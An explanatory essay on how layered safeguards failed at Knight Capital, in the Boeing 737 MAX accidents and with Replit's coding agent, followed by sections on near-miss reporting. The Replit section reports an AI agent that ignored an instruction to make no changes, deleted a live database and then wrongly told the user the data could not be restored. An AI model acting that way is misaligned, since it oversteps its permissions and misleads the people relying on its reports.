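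On 1 August 2012, 45 minutes of faulty trading cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Two years later, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, that server ran Power Peg without a working counter to stop it.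 The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

| Safeguard | What it did | Why it didn't prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Second check of the installation | Nothing | Knight didn't require one |
| Automated emails | Reported a Power Peg error 97 times before the market opened | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| Checks on incoming orders | Accepted 212 genuine orders | The fault was in the router, after these checks |
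| Price limit | Nothing | It didn't cover orders received before the opening |
| $2 million limit on the account receiving the excess trades | Nothing | Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders |
| Risk-monitoring screen | Showed the positions growing | It raised no alarm, didn't show the limits and fell behind |
| Emergency repair | Removed the new code from the seven correct servers | This activated Power Peg on those servers too |

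The unconnected limit was probably the most costly gap. Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, or an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. Even disconnecting the router by hand after one minute would have prevented about 98% of the unwanted trading. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to diagnose the router while it was still trading.

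Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, when the rule requiring checks before orders reach an exchange took effect. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this, which adjusted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

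On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the error set off a false stall warning, which shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and made his speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, began to push the nose down. Each time the captain used a switch to bring it back up, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later.

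This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little and was soon pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the 75-pound limit in the certification rules. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) also covers the second accident, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, which killed 157 people. After the first accident, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots how to respond to a false MCAS activation. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the tail surface. But the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest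 they later turned the motor back on. Soon afterwards MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived.

| Safeguard | What it did | Why it didn't prevent the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | It relied on a faulty sensor |
| The other sensor | Gave a very different reading | MCAS didn't compare the two |
| Sensor-disagreement alert | Nothing on the Lion Air flight | A software error had left it out of aircraft without an optional display |
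| Pulling back on the column | Failed to stop the tail from moving | Boeing had disabled this cut-out while MCAS was acting |
| Cut-out switches | Stopped MCAS for a time in Ethiopia | The Lion Air crew didn't use them, and the Ethiopian crew still had to hold the nose up |
| Boeing's safety assessment | Rated a false activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic" | It assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly |

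Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots faced no false stall warning or conflicting displays. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully.

MCAS shows how a safeguard can become a hazard. A false alarm can distract people if the device only warns them, but it can directly cause an accident if the device acts on it. Boeing told investigators of 25 stall warnings during or soon after take-off on 737s over 17 years, or about one in every 10 million flight hours, mostly due to faulty angle-of-attack sensors. Such a fault could produce false warnings and readings on earlier 737s, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to push the nose down.

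Checking a second sensor would have made a false activation much less likely. If two sensors disagree, the software can stop acting and warn the crew, even though it can't determine which is right. The crew then loses MCAS, which pilots seldom need in normal flying. Boeing's redesigned version compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.

### Replit's coding agent

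In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database. According to Fortune, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

| Safeguard | What it did | Result |
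|---|---|---|
| Instruction to make no changes | Gave the agent a rule in words | Nothing blocked the command when the agent broke the rule |
| Separate database for development | Nothing | The agent could reach the live data while working on the software |
| The agent's report of the damage | Told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data | The report was wrong |
| Rollback to an earlier copy | Restored the data | Lemkin recovered the records |

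Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. With separate databases, the same mistaken command would have destroyed only test data.

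There is much less public evidence than in the other cases. It consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots and Masad's short reply, with no independent investigation. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. It is clearer that every safeguard meant to prevent the deletion failed or was missing, and that the backup limited the harm.

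### How the safeguards failed together

Uber had a reason for each safeguard it weakened. Disabling Volvo's automatic braking avoided a conflict between two systems, delaying its own braking reduced false alarms, and removing the second operator let it run more cars. But each decision increased its reliance on the remaining driver, and someone reviewing them one at a time could have approved them all without noticing that a single distracted person was now the backup for everything else. Similarly, when Boeing discovered that the sensor-disagreement alert was missing from some aircraft, it decided that this wasn't a safety problem, partly because maintenance crews had other alerts, and left the repair for a later software update.

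Several safeguards also depended on the same information. On the Lion Air flight, one bad sensor both activated MCAS and produced misleading warnings that made the problem harder to diagnose. This is a common-cause failure, which a properly separated shutdown system avoids by having its own sensor. In Tempe, Uber's braking and its alert to the driver depended on the same prediction of the woman's path, so the late prediction delayed both. Volvo's system would have made its own prediction. Lemkin had a similar problem, because the agent that had deleted his data was also his first source of advice on whether he could recover it.

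Knight's 97 emails are the clearest example of warnings that nobody was assigned to act on. They began about an hour and a half before the market opened, and the SEC concluded that acting on them could have prevented the loss. However, the SEC's order doesn't include the number of similar emails Knight's staff received on ordinary days. If there were hundreds, a person could not reasonably have been expected to spot the important ones, and Knight would have needed to turn this type of message into a proper alarm and tell someone how to respond to it.

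Safeguards often gave people an unrealistically short time to act. In Tempe, the driver had only 0.2 seconds to react after the alert. For the 737 MAX, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air captain did pull back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, but working out what was wrong took much longer. A different crew, flying the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They then used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

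### What accident reports leave out

An accident report describes a case in which the safeguards failed, so a collection of such reports makes safeguards look worse than they are. Suppose a fleet of test cars meets 1,000 emergencies. The software handles 900, the safety drivers handle 95 of the remaining 100, and five end in a crash. Without the drivers there would have been 100 crashes, but the accident reports will describe only the five that the drivers failed to prevent.

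The NTSB report on the Tempe accident has the same gap. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the accident, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The report doesn't include how often an operator or the software avoided hitting one of them.

It is also hard to tell how much each contributing factor mattered. KNKT listed nine factors for the Lion Air accident (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Some, such as poor communication between pilots or an incomplete maintenance record, probably occur on many flights that land safely. An investigator can show how a factor contributed to one accident, but needs data from uneventful flights to estimate how much it raises the risk.

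### Near-miss reporting

Reports of near misses fill part of this gap. In the example above, suppose the drivers report 40 of the 95 crashes they prevented. An analyst would then know of 45 cases that reached a driver, five of which ended in a crash, and would estimate a miss rate of 11%. The true rate is 5%, but an estimate from crash reports alone would be 100%.

The best-known system of this kind is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. It grew out of an accident in December 1974, when a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Washington. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

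Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can now report a mistake or hazard to NASA in confidence. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to its public database, and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. It also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA collects the reports because pilots might not trust the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

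NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is. People report only what they notice and choose to write down, and the promise of a waived penalty especially encourages them to report rule violations. A report can also suggest the wrong cause. After the Lion Air accident, a few American pilots reported that a 737 MAX had unexpectedly pitched down soon after they switched on the autopilot. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, so it probably didn't cause those events. But one of the captains also complained that the flight manual was inadequate, and that warning was valid because the manual didn't explain MCAS.

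The Lion Air flight on the evening before the accident was a near miss that the airline failed to recognise. The captain reported the disagreements in speed and altitude, but didn't mention the stall warning or the cut-out switches. Because the sensor-disagreement alert was missing, the maintenance instructions led the engineers to tests that couldn't reveal the faulty sensor. A duty manager read the captain's report and treated it as a routine technical problem. The safety department didn't process it until office hours the next day, after the aircraft had taken off again early that morning. KNKT considered the evening flight a serious incident that should have led to an investigation. NASA's system would probably have been too slow to help before the morning flight. The next crew needed a complete maintenance record and someone with the authority to keep the aircraft on the ground.

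Knight did act on an earlier incident, but too narrowly. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live prices. The firm restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These changes might have prevented a repeat of the same mistake, but Knight didn't consider whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. Ten months later, the router sent faulty orders.

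Automated systems can record many near misses without relying on people to volunteer reports. Uber already asked the operators of its test cars to mark on a tablet whether a takeover had been critical. A trading firm can log every order that its limits block, and a software company can log every command that an agent tries to run without permission. These logs include false alarms, so someone still has to work out what would have happened without the safeguard. For a test car, engineers can replay the recorded scene in a simulator without the driver's intervention and see whether the car would have hit anyone.
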